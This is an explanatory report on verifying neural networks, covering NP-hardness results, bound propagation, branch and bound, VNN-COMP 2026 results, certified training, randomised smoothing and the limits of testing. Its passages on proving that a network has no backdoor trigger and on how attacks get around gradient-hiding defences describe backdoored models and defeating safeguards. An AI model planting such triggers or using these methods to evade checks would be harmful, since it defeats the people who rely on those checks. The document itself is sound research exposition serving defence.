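| ReLU network with a fixed number of ReLUs | Polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU network in general | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues, repaired by Sälzer and Lange |

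### Simplifications that don't help

A network doesn't have to be deep or elaborate to be hard to verify. The network that Sälzer and Lange used for the grey image has just one hidden layer. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, it needs 600 ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause. In a separate theorem for networks with more layers, they showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is zero, one particular positive number or one particular negative number. Both results assume that the number of inputs can grow with the formula.

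Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Suppose the smallest change that fools a network has size r₀, and a fast verifier can only prove robustness up to some smaller size r. Weng and colleagues proved for the l1 norm that, if P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that r₀/r stays below about ln n for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so no such method can guarantee that r₀ is at most, say, five times r for large networks in general. Under the stronger assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, even some methods slower than polynomial time can't provide the guarantee. Approximate methods can do much better on particular networks. The bounds that Weng and colleagues computed for small networks were within a factor of two to three of the exact answer.

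Some networks probably remain hard to verify even when a little random noise keeps their weights from lining up perfectly. By contrast, noise of this kind explains why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice even though contrived examples can slow it down. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considered networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and added independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to each weight and bias. He showed that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

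The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment makes every clause true or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard despite the gap between them. Soltanalian's network has one hidden layer, and its largest possible output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true at once. With 600 clauses, that is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if it doesn't. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 190, so noise would have to shift the output by at least 10 to change the right answer. Both this margin and the combined effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the margin is larger. For m clauses, the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or e⁻⁷⁵ for 600 clauses.

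Verification remains hard even when a network is narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verifying even a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete when the network has four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, but can have any number of layers. For tree ensembles, by contrast, the problem is manageable when the number of inputs is small and fixed. With six neurons per layer, the hardness result extends to networks that use common smooth functions instead of the ReLU, even when the verifier may ignore borderline cases.

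They also considered networks that feed their output back in as the next input, as a controller that acts repeatedly on a machine might. They asked whether any permitted starting point ever leads to a forbidden state. If an algorithm's permitted running time grows with the number of steps, this problem is NP-complete. If it grows only with the number of digits needed to write that number down, so ten digits can stand for billions of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The last two results don't depend on P and NP being different. They hold because a network with four neurons per layer can imitate any computer program, given enough repetitions, and questions about what an arbitrary program will eventually do can be undecidable. This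 problem doesn't arise for an image classifier that runs once per picture.

### What these theorems leave open about trained networks

Each hardness theorem rules out a method that is fast on every network of a certain kind, without showing that any particular network is hard to verify. The proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, not networks trained on photographs or emails. Soltanalian notes that fast methods may exist for networks with few undecided neurons, special designs or large margins produced by training.

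A proof can take far less work in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions and had 300 ReLUs each. Those ReLUs can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, but the method could ignore many of them during its search.

Tree ensembles are also hard to check in theory but can be checked in practice. After proving their theorem, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote an exact solver for tree ensembles and found its running times acceptable on all the common models they tried. Using the solver on a handwritten digit task, they found that tree ensembles were easier to fool than linear models, an RBF support vector machine and a deep network, despite having competitive accuracy.

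The difficulty of verification does not protect a network from attackers either. In the worst case, finding an adversarial example is as hard as deciding whether one exists. But for many ordinary networks, a single gradient step finds an adversarial example, which also proves that a small change can fool the network. A long proof is needed only when attacks have failed and someone wants to know whether a better one would succeed. The difficulty of exact verification therefore matters most for networks that already seem robust.

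### Why a proof around one image is not a proof of security

Suppose a verifier proves that no l-infinity change of up to 0.1 alters a network's answer on a particular test image. The proof covers only that image, so an attacker can start from a different one. If the verifier certifies 9,000 out of 10,000 test images, we can estimate how often a similar proof would succeed on new images, but we have no guarantee about any particular one.

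A useful classifier can't be robust at every possible input. A picture of a cat can be turned into a picture of a dog through a series of changes, each smaller than ε. Somewhere along the way the classifier's answer has to switch, and the images on either side of the switch are within ε of each other. Wurm (2024) notes for this reason that robustness at every input hardly ever occurs. A guarantee would have to cover only realistic images, but there is no precise definition of a realistic image that a verifier could use.

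A proof around one image also covers only one type of change. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by a single pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, a much larger change than an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows. Protecting a model against one type of change can also make it weaker against others. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble to resist attacks that change few input values, and that this made it weaker against attacks limited by the l1 or l2 norm.

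Some threats don't involve small changes. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) examined how hard it would be to rule out several of these. Non-interference, for example, requires that a network's output never depend on the secret part of its input. For ReLU networks, checking this property is co-NP-complete, as is checking robustness.

Proving that a network has no backdoor is harder than proving that no small change will fool it. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in a picture, and then gives the answer chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. A verifier must determine whether any patch forces this answer on all images. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities, and checking even one means determining whether it works on every image. Wurm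 proved that this problem belongs to a class one level above NP and co-NP, and is among the hardest problems in that class. Unless many complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same, no method can solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks. The theorem assumes that each pixel of the trigger comes from a finite list of values. Whether the problem is equally hard when pixels can take any value is an open question.

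A network could pass a robustness check on every test image and still contain a backdoor. The test images don't include the trigger, and adding it would usually change an image by more than the check covers.

Faults in a network's stored weights pose a separate problem. A memory error can flip a bit, and some low-power chips store every weight only approximately. Wurm asked whether any permitted input could produce an unsafe output if the weights can vary within given tolerances. This question is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The proof allows some weights to appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional networks. Tighter tolerances don't make the problem easier, and the proof doesn't need ReLUs. A deep network with no nonlinear function is easy to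 verify when its weights are known, but uncertain weights in one layer multiply those in the next, which makes the problem nonlinear.

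## How large a network can be verified today, and at what cost?

Verifiers can now prove properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, but they fail on many tasks with networks more than a thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many of its ReLUs a permitted change to the input could switch on or off. Exact verification can take exponential time, so practical tools start with a fast estimate and search further only where that estimate is too loose to settle the question.

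### Interval bounds

The simplest way to estimate the range of a network's outputs is interval bound propagation. For each unit in the first layer, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest values that any permitted input could produce. It then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the interval method gives a range of −4 to 4, but y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The interval method's range is too wide because it keeps only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, which can't both equal 2 at once, since y₁ = 2 requires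 x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

The error grows with depth. If the network keeps repeating this layer, every two layers double the true range but quadruple the calculated one. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, while the interval method gives −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect in networks for handwritten digits when they used intervals instead of a tighter method for some intermediate calculations. The limits on the outputs moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

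Intervals are never too narrow, so any proof based on them is valid. In a deep network, though, they are usually too wide to prove anything unless the designers trained the network with intervals in mind.

### Linear bounds

The CROWN method accounts for how units are related by bounding the output with a formula in the original inputs. For y₁ + y₂, the formula is 2x₁, which gives the exact range. ReLUs complicate this because they aren't linear.

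Suppose the network applies a ReLU to each unit before adding them, so its score is

s = max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂),

and it chooses class A when s is below 2.5. The highest possible score is 2, so no permitted change can alter the answer. The interval method can't prove this, because it gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 2 and the score a range of 0 to 4.

CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If the ReLU's input z can be anything from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

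max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives s ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This bound is better than 4 but still not below 2.5. For the lower bound, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

All the slack in this example comes from ReLUs that can switch between on and off. A ReLU that always stays on or always stays off is already linear, so it needs no approximation. When z ranges from −2 to 2, the upper line is up to 1 above the ReLU.

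### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can choose an undecided ReLU and consider separately what happens when it is on and when it is off. This is called branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a tree that starts with the original problem and adds two branches at each split. On the example, it works as follows:

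1. With no splits, the upper bound on s is 3, so the verifier splits on y₁.
2. If y₁ is negative, the first ReLU gives 0. The score is then at most y₂/2 + 1, which is never more than 2, so this case is proved.
3. If y₁ is zero or more, the first ReLU gives y₁. The score is at most y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits this case on y₂.
4. If y₂ is also zero or more, the score is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If y₂ is negative, the score is y₁, which is also at most 2.

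The proof is complete after five sets of bounds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier examined only three final cases because the bound in step 2 covered two of them at once. In a large network, a good bound near the top of the tree can remove millions of combinations.

The size of the tree depends on the network. Ren and colleagues recorded 163 subproblems for one digit-recognition network and 2,535 for a deeper one. Because bounds usually get tighter with every split, they tried splitting several ReLUs at once and then searching back for the point where the proof first succeeds. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%, but the tree still grows exponentially on hard problems.

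### Results from the verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. In 2026, most tools ran on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 24 GB graphics card. The average time limit in the main track ranged from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes, depending on the set of tasks.

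The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds above with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and disproved 1,182 by finding counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the task sets, with approximate time limits.

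| Networks | Parameters | Time per task | Proved | Disproved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles written as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
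| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which tasks people submitted. Almost a third came from one set that uses networks with about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those tasks. A deliberately basic tool, which tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 46% of all the tasks. But the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets are harder than a random selection of images, because the team that proposed them had removed the tasks that plain CROWN could already prove.

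Some problems that used to be difficult are now routine. When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, each property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the two-minute limit. Four tools also solved every logic puzzle, where the networks encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. 3-SAT is the kind of problem that makes verification NP-hard, but the tools can evidently solve puzzles of this size.

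The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 tasks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Teams had the same choice of machines in both years, but the main track had 16 sets of tasks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the higher number solved in 2026 doesn't measure progress.

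VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition. It has about a seventh as many parameters as the adversarially trained ImageNet network described earlier, and far fewer than a modern language model. Verifying it means proving 18 statements about particular images, and some of these statements allow a change to only one pixel.

### Undecided ReLUs matter more than parameters

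VGG-16 has more than 1,800 times as many parameters as either vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 tasks and only 62% of the transformer tasks. This is partly because changing one pixel affects only a small patch of a convolutional network's early layers, so most of the ReLUs there can't switch between active and inactive. Transformers also contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU, which need their own approximations.

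A set of tasks called ReluSplitter provides a cleaner test, because it makes networks harder to verify without changing the function they compute. It does so by turning ReLUs that are always on or always off into undecided ones. To see how this is possible, suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU always outputs z. Over that range, the expression

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

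also equals z, but it contains two ReLUs that can both switch. The output is the same for every permitted input, so an attacker gains nothing, while the verifier has two more ReLUs to deal with. The two best tools still solved all 120 of these tasks, but the basic tool without branching solved only 43%.

### Memory

Branch and bound also needs a lot of memory. To save time, α,β-CROWN calculates bounds for thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics card. For each one, it stores the adjustable slopes of the lines that bound the ReLUs.

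Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the verifier's memory use on a digit network whose weights take up only 1.5 MB. The verifier used 212 MB with batches of up to 512 subproblems. It used 1.5 GB, about a thousand times the size of the weights, with batches of up to 4,096, and processed almost 50,000 subproblems in ten rounds. On a larger network for CIFAR-100, the weights took up about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB.

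Dividing the weights between two graphics cards, as companies do when training large models, saved almost no memory during branch and bound, because the weights were such a small part of the total. When calculating linear bounds without branching, it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds exactly the same.

Dividing the calculations as well as the weights saved more memory. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one card to 13.5 GB on each of two. In deeper networks, however, the implementation had to use intervals for some intermediate bounds, which caused the large errors described earlier. It also doesn't yet divide the slopes between cards, which would address the main use of memory.

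### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. One new tool received 955 penalties, mainly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. α,β-CROWN received one, in a set of tasks designed to catch false proofs by using counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

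The competition's organisers can't catch every false proof. They can usually refute a tool's claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the people who set the tasks had already removed images on which an attack succeeded, so these tasks are poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties on other tasks.

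Even a tool without bugs can give a wrong result for the network as it runs on a computer. Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers usually store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms of each weighted sum.

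*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. SoftSign computes x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives a smaller result, about 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that the function never falls would therefore be false for the program. Manino and colleagues note that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs by neural network verifiers.

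This problem affected the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted more of the other tools' proofs. CORA's incorrect results rose from 2 to 20, and those of SobolBox, which doesn't guarantee its proofs, rose from 55 to 437.

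In 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample that works only within a tolerance can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. This makes the scoring fairer, but it doesn't show how the network will behave on different hardware. Rounding matters most when the proved margin is tiny. A designer can guard against it by requiring a margin larger than rounding could erase, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for it when run on an ordinary processor, but its guarantee doesn't extend to graphics cards.

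Another option is to verify the network's program code, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

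Designers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which lowers an upper limit on the loss, usually calculated from interval bounds. The network then learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Adversarial training, by contrast, covers only the changes that its attack finds.

Using intervals for this may seem odd when CROWN gives tighter bounds. But Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results, apparently because it makes the loss harder to minimise. Training on intervals alone restricts the network too much, so the best methods combine them with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues use a loss of the form

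(1 − α) × (difference from a teacher under attack) + α × (interval loss),

where the teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. Lowering α makes the network more accurate on ordinary images. Up to a point it also raises certified accuracy, but below that point the verifier can prove much less.

The table compares the teachers with the networks trained to be verifiable. All the figures are percentages, and "attacked" means accuracy under the AutoAttack tests.

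| Task and l-infinity budget | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attacked | Verifiable: clean | Verifiable: attacked | Verifiable: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

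The teachers resisted attack at least as well in most of these tests, but they were almost impossible to verify. Melis and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it couldn't prove any teacher robust on any of them. Ten images are a small sample, but the contrast with the verifiable networks is clear. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true share of images on which no allowed change fools the verifiable network is between 65.1% and 68.4%. For its teacher, the attack gives an upper limit of 72.4%, but the verifier gives almost no lower limit.

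Making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy a little on digits but a lot on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one network from the 2026 competition has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinarily trained networks. At 8/255, the verifiable networks classify less than 60% of unaltered images correctly, and their certified accuracy is about half the 73.7% that the best adversarially trained network achieves under attack.

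Making these networks wider has mixed effects. The competition organisers' results include two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, trained for a budget of 2/255. The wider one is more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4% against 83.5%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3% against 66.0%. The verifier also ran out of time on more images for the wider network, 14.3% against 6.6%. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Its lower score could therefore mean either that it is less robust or that its robustness is harder to prove. At 8/255, the wider and narrower networks timed out about equally often.

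These tests are also slow. Of 60,000 image checks across six such networks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without giving an answer. Those checks took about 35 days of computing time.

### Limiting the slope

Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, so verifying them doesn't require a search. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Suppose changing every input value by at most ε can change each class score by at most ε. If the top score is 0.9 and the next is 0.7, an attacker can lower the first and raise the second, narrowing the gap by at most 2ε, so the answer is safe for any ε below 0.1. The check takes one ordinary run of the network, however many parameters it has.

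By contrast, AlexNet's limit of about 790,000 is far too large to prove anything useful. A network needs a small enough limit built in from the start, which restricts what it can learn.

SortNet is a network of this kind. Its built-in limit means the proof takes little computation, but doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (40.4%), and its accuracy on unaltered images is 54.8%. But at 2/255 its certified accuracy is only 56.9%, and on TinyImageNet it is 18.2%, well below the best ReLU networks.

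### Classifiers that can't be fooled by additions

A malware detector can offer a different guarantee if attackers can add features to a file but can't remove the harmful ones. The detector must be a monotone classifier, which means that adding a feature never lowers its score. If it flags a file, it will also flag every version of that file with any features added. Unlike a proof around one test image, this guarantee covers all inputs.

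A linear classifier or a ReLU network is monotone if none of its weights is negative, because neither a ReLU nor a sum with nonnegative weights decreases when its inputs increase. A designer can therefore build a complex model and know that it is monotone without running a verifier.

But a monotone model can't use evidence that a file is harmless. In the four-word spam filter described at the start, a message with "free" and "meeting" scores 1, below the threshold of 1.5, and gets through. Without the negative weight on "meeting", it scores 2 and the filter blocks it.

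In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer and colleagues (2018) measured how much requiring a detector to be monotone reduces malware detection. Their monotone detector, trained and tested on more than a million programs, caught 62% of newer malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, a drop of about 13% compared with an unrestricted detector. The guarantee also fails if an attacker can remove or disguise a harmful feature without breaking the malware.

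### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for networks that are too large for branch and bound, because it uses only their outputs. It creates a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change this vote can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel, and the network gives the winning class with a probability of at least p, where p is more than half. No change with an l2 norm below

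σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.32. With p = 0.99, it is 0.58.

The formula comes from the linear case. If an image lies at a distance r from a flat boundary, noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(r/σ), so p determines r. Cohen and his co-authors showed that a flat boundary is the worst case, so a network with a more complicated boundary and the same p can't be easier to fool once its answers go through the vote.

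Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample, typically 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and with the usual setting the method has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of certifying too large a distance for an image.

The number of noisy copies needed rises steeply with the distance to be proved. Even if the network gives the same answer on every copy, 1,000 copies can prove a distance of only about 2.5σ at this level of confidence. With 100,000 copies, the distance rises to 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. More noise also extends the guarantee, but it hides details that the network needs to recognise the image.

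On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of test images against l2 changes of up to 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered images right. Other methods at the time couldn't certify networks of this size. But an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values alters each one by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, so anyone who runs the network once, without noise, loses it.

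### Why proofs about ordinary software are easier

AI has recently greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about ordinary software. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Similar work used to take experts years, and the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

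Learned models are harder to verify than ordinary programs, partly because nobody can write down everything they should do. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts image recognition with a program that calculates factorials. Alan Turing could prove such a program correct in 1949 because mathematics defines a factorial exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cat, so people train a network on examples instead of writing a program. Verifiers can therefore prove only narrower properties, such as robustness around one image.

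Turing's proof also dealt with one instruction at a time and then combined the results. Programmers usually divide software into parts with separate purposes, which helps keep such proofs manageable. In a trained network, the answer often depends on thousands of units together. Bounding each unit separately loses information about how their values are related, as it did for y₁ and y₂.

When a proof about ordinary software fails because of a bug, a programmer can often fix the relevant lines. A counterexample for a neural network rarely identifies a particular weight to change, so the designer usually has to retrain the network. Because retraining changes many weights at once, the earlier proofs no longer apply.

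AI can still help by improving the tools, as Vibecheck's second place suggests. It could also help make the proofs more trustworthy. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to provide proofs that a separate program can check, though the organisers want this in the long term. Checking such proofs would expose false claims that the competition can miss, but someone would still have to find the proofs.

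## What can testing show when proof is out of reach?

Most networks in use are too large for a verifier, so their owners rely on tests. Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a model fails by chance, but they reveal little about how often it fails when someone chooses inputs to fool it. Attacks are a better test of that, although one may fail only because it was weak. If the tester didn't train the model, it may have weaknesses that no efficient test can find.

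### What a clean record proves

If a tester draws n inputs independently at random from those a model will receive, and the model fails on none of them, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure put the rate below about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million such tests. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

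The formula doesn't involve the number of parameters or layers, so a deep network needs no more tests than a linear classifier. Each test takes longer on a larger model only because running the model takes longer.

However, the limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If the model fails on one input in a billion, three million random tests will almost certainly miss the problem. An attacker needs to find only one such input and may be able to use it repeatedly.

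The 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier shows how much random testing can miss. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction flips its answer. If coin tosses decide the direction for each pixel instead, the chance of a flip is below one in 10⁴⁴, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs. No feasible number of random tests would expose this weakness, but anyone with the weights can find it by adding up their absolute values.

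### Random noise as a test

Deep networks can look just as stable. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. For each image, they used a gradient attack to find a small change that fooled the network, then applied 2,000 random changes with l2 lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the attack.

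Even the longest random changes rarely caused an error. When telling aeroplanes from cats, the network usually still recognised the aeroplane, even though the noise made it hard for a person to make out. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 tests without an error at one length would show that fewer than 0.15% of random changes of that length fool the network, but a deliberately chosen change a tenth as long would still fool it.

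Sutton and his co-authors explain this with a model that has a linear classifier. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely. In many dimensions, though, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every input is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side of it. The classifier is therefore almost always right, and a chosen change of length 0.1 fools it on almost every input. For a random change of length up to δ, the chance of an error is at most

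(1 − (0.05/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of input values. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. With δ = 2.5, which is 50 times the typical distance to the boundary, the chance is at most about two in a billion. A tester would need 500 million random changes, on average, to see one failure.

Sutton and colleagues proved similar results for curved boundaries, so noise is a poor test of complex models too. Adding noise to their networks' training images greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much harder to fool. Randomised smoothing uses noise more successfully because the noise is part of the classification itself.

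### Defences that hide the gradient

A gradient attack is a much stronger test, provided that the gradient shows how to change the input to fool the model. The early attacks on PDF detectors stalled where a network's score was flat, which made the network look more robust than it was. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this problem had misled much of the field. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable.

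Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before a linear classifier multiplies it by a weight of 2. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 doesn't change the score, because both values round to 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. But raising the pixel to 0.46 makes it round to 0.5 and increases the score by 0.2. An attacker can get around the rounding by including it when calculating the score and ignoring it when calculating the gradient, which is then 2.

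Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. To attack defences that transform the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations. When a defence ran so many steps in sequence that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, they rewrote the problem using other variables whose gradient did neither.

They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets the designers had set. Tested without the adversarial training that some designers had added, four of the methods fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5%, one to 9%, and the partly broken one to 55%. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what its designers had reported.

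The 2018 paper also lists five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps
- an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful

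Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake because the signs don't cover every case. They focus mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network.

A linear classifier's gradient can't be hidden, because it is the model's list of weights. Only a model with some nonlinear step can have a gradient that misleads an attack. Complexity therefore makes a failed attack weaker evidence of robustness, as well as making proofs harder to find.

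### Attacks adapted to the defence

After 2018, designers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit how a particular defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and still got past them all. No single strategy worked on every defence.

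Designers have an obvious reason to stop looking once their attacks fail. But their task is also harder than their critics', because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, they have to show that no attack works, while a critic has to find only one that does.

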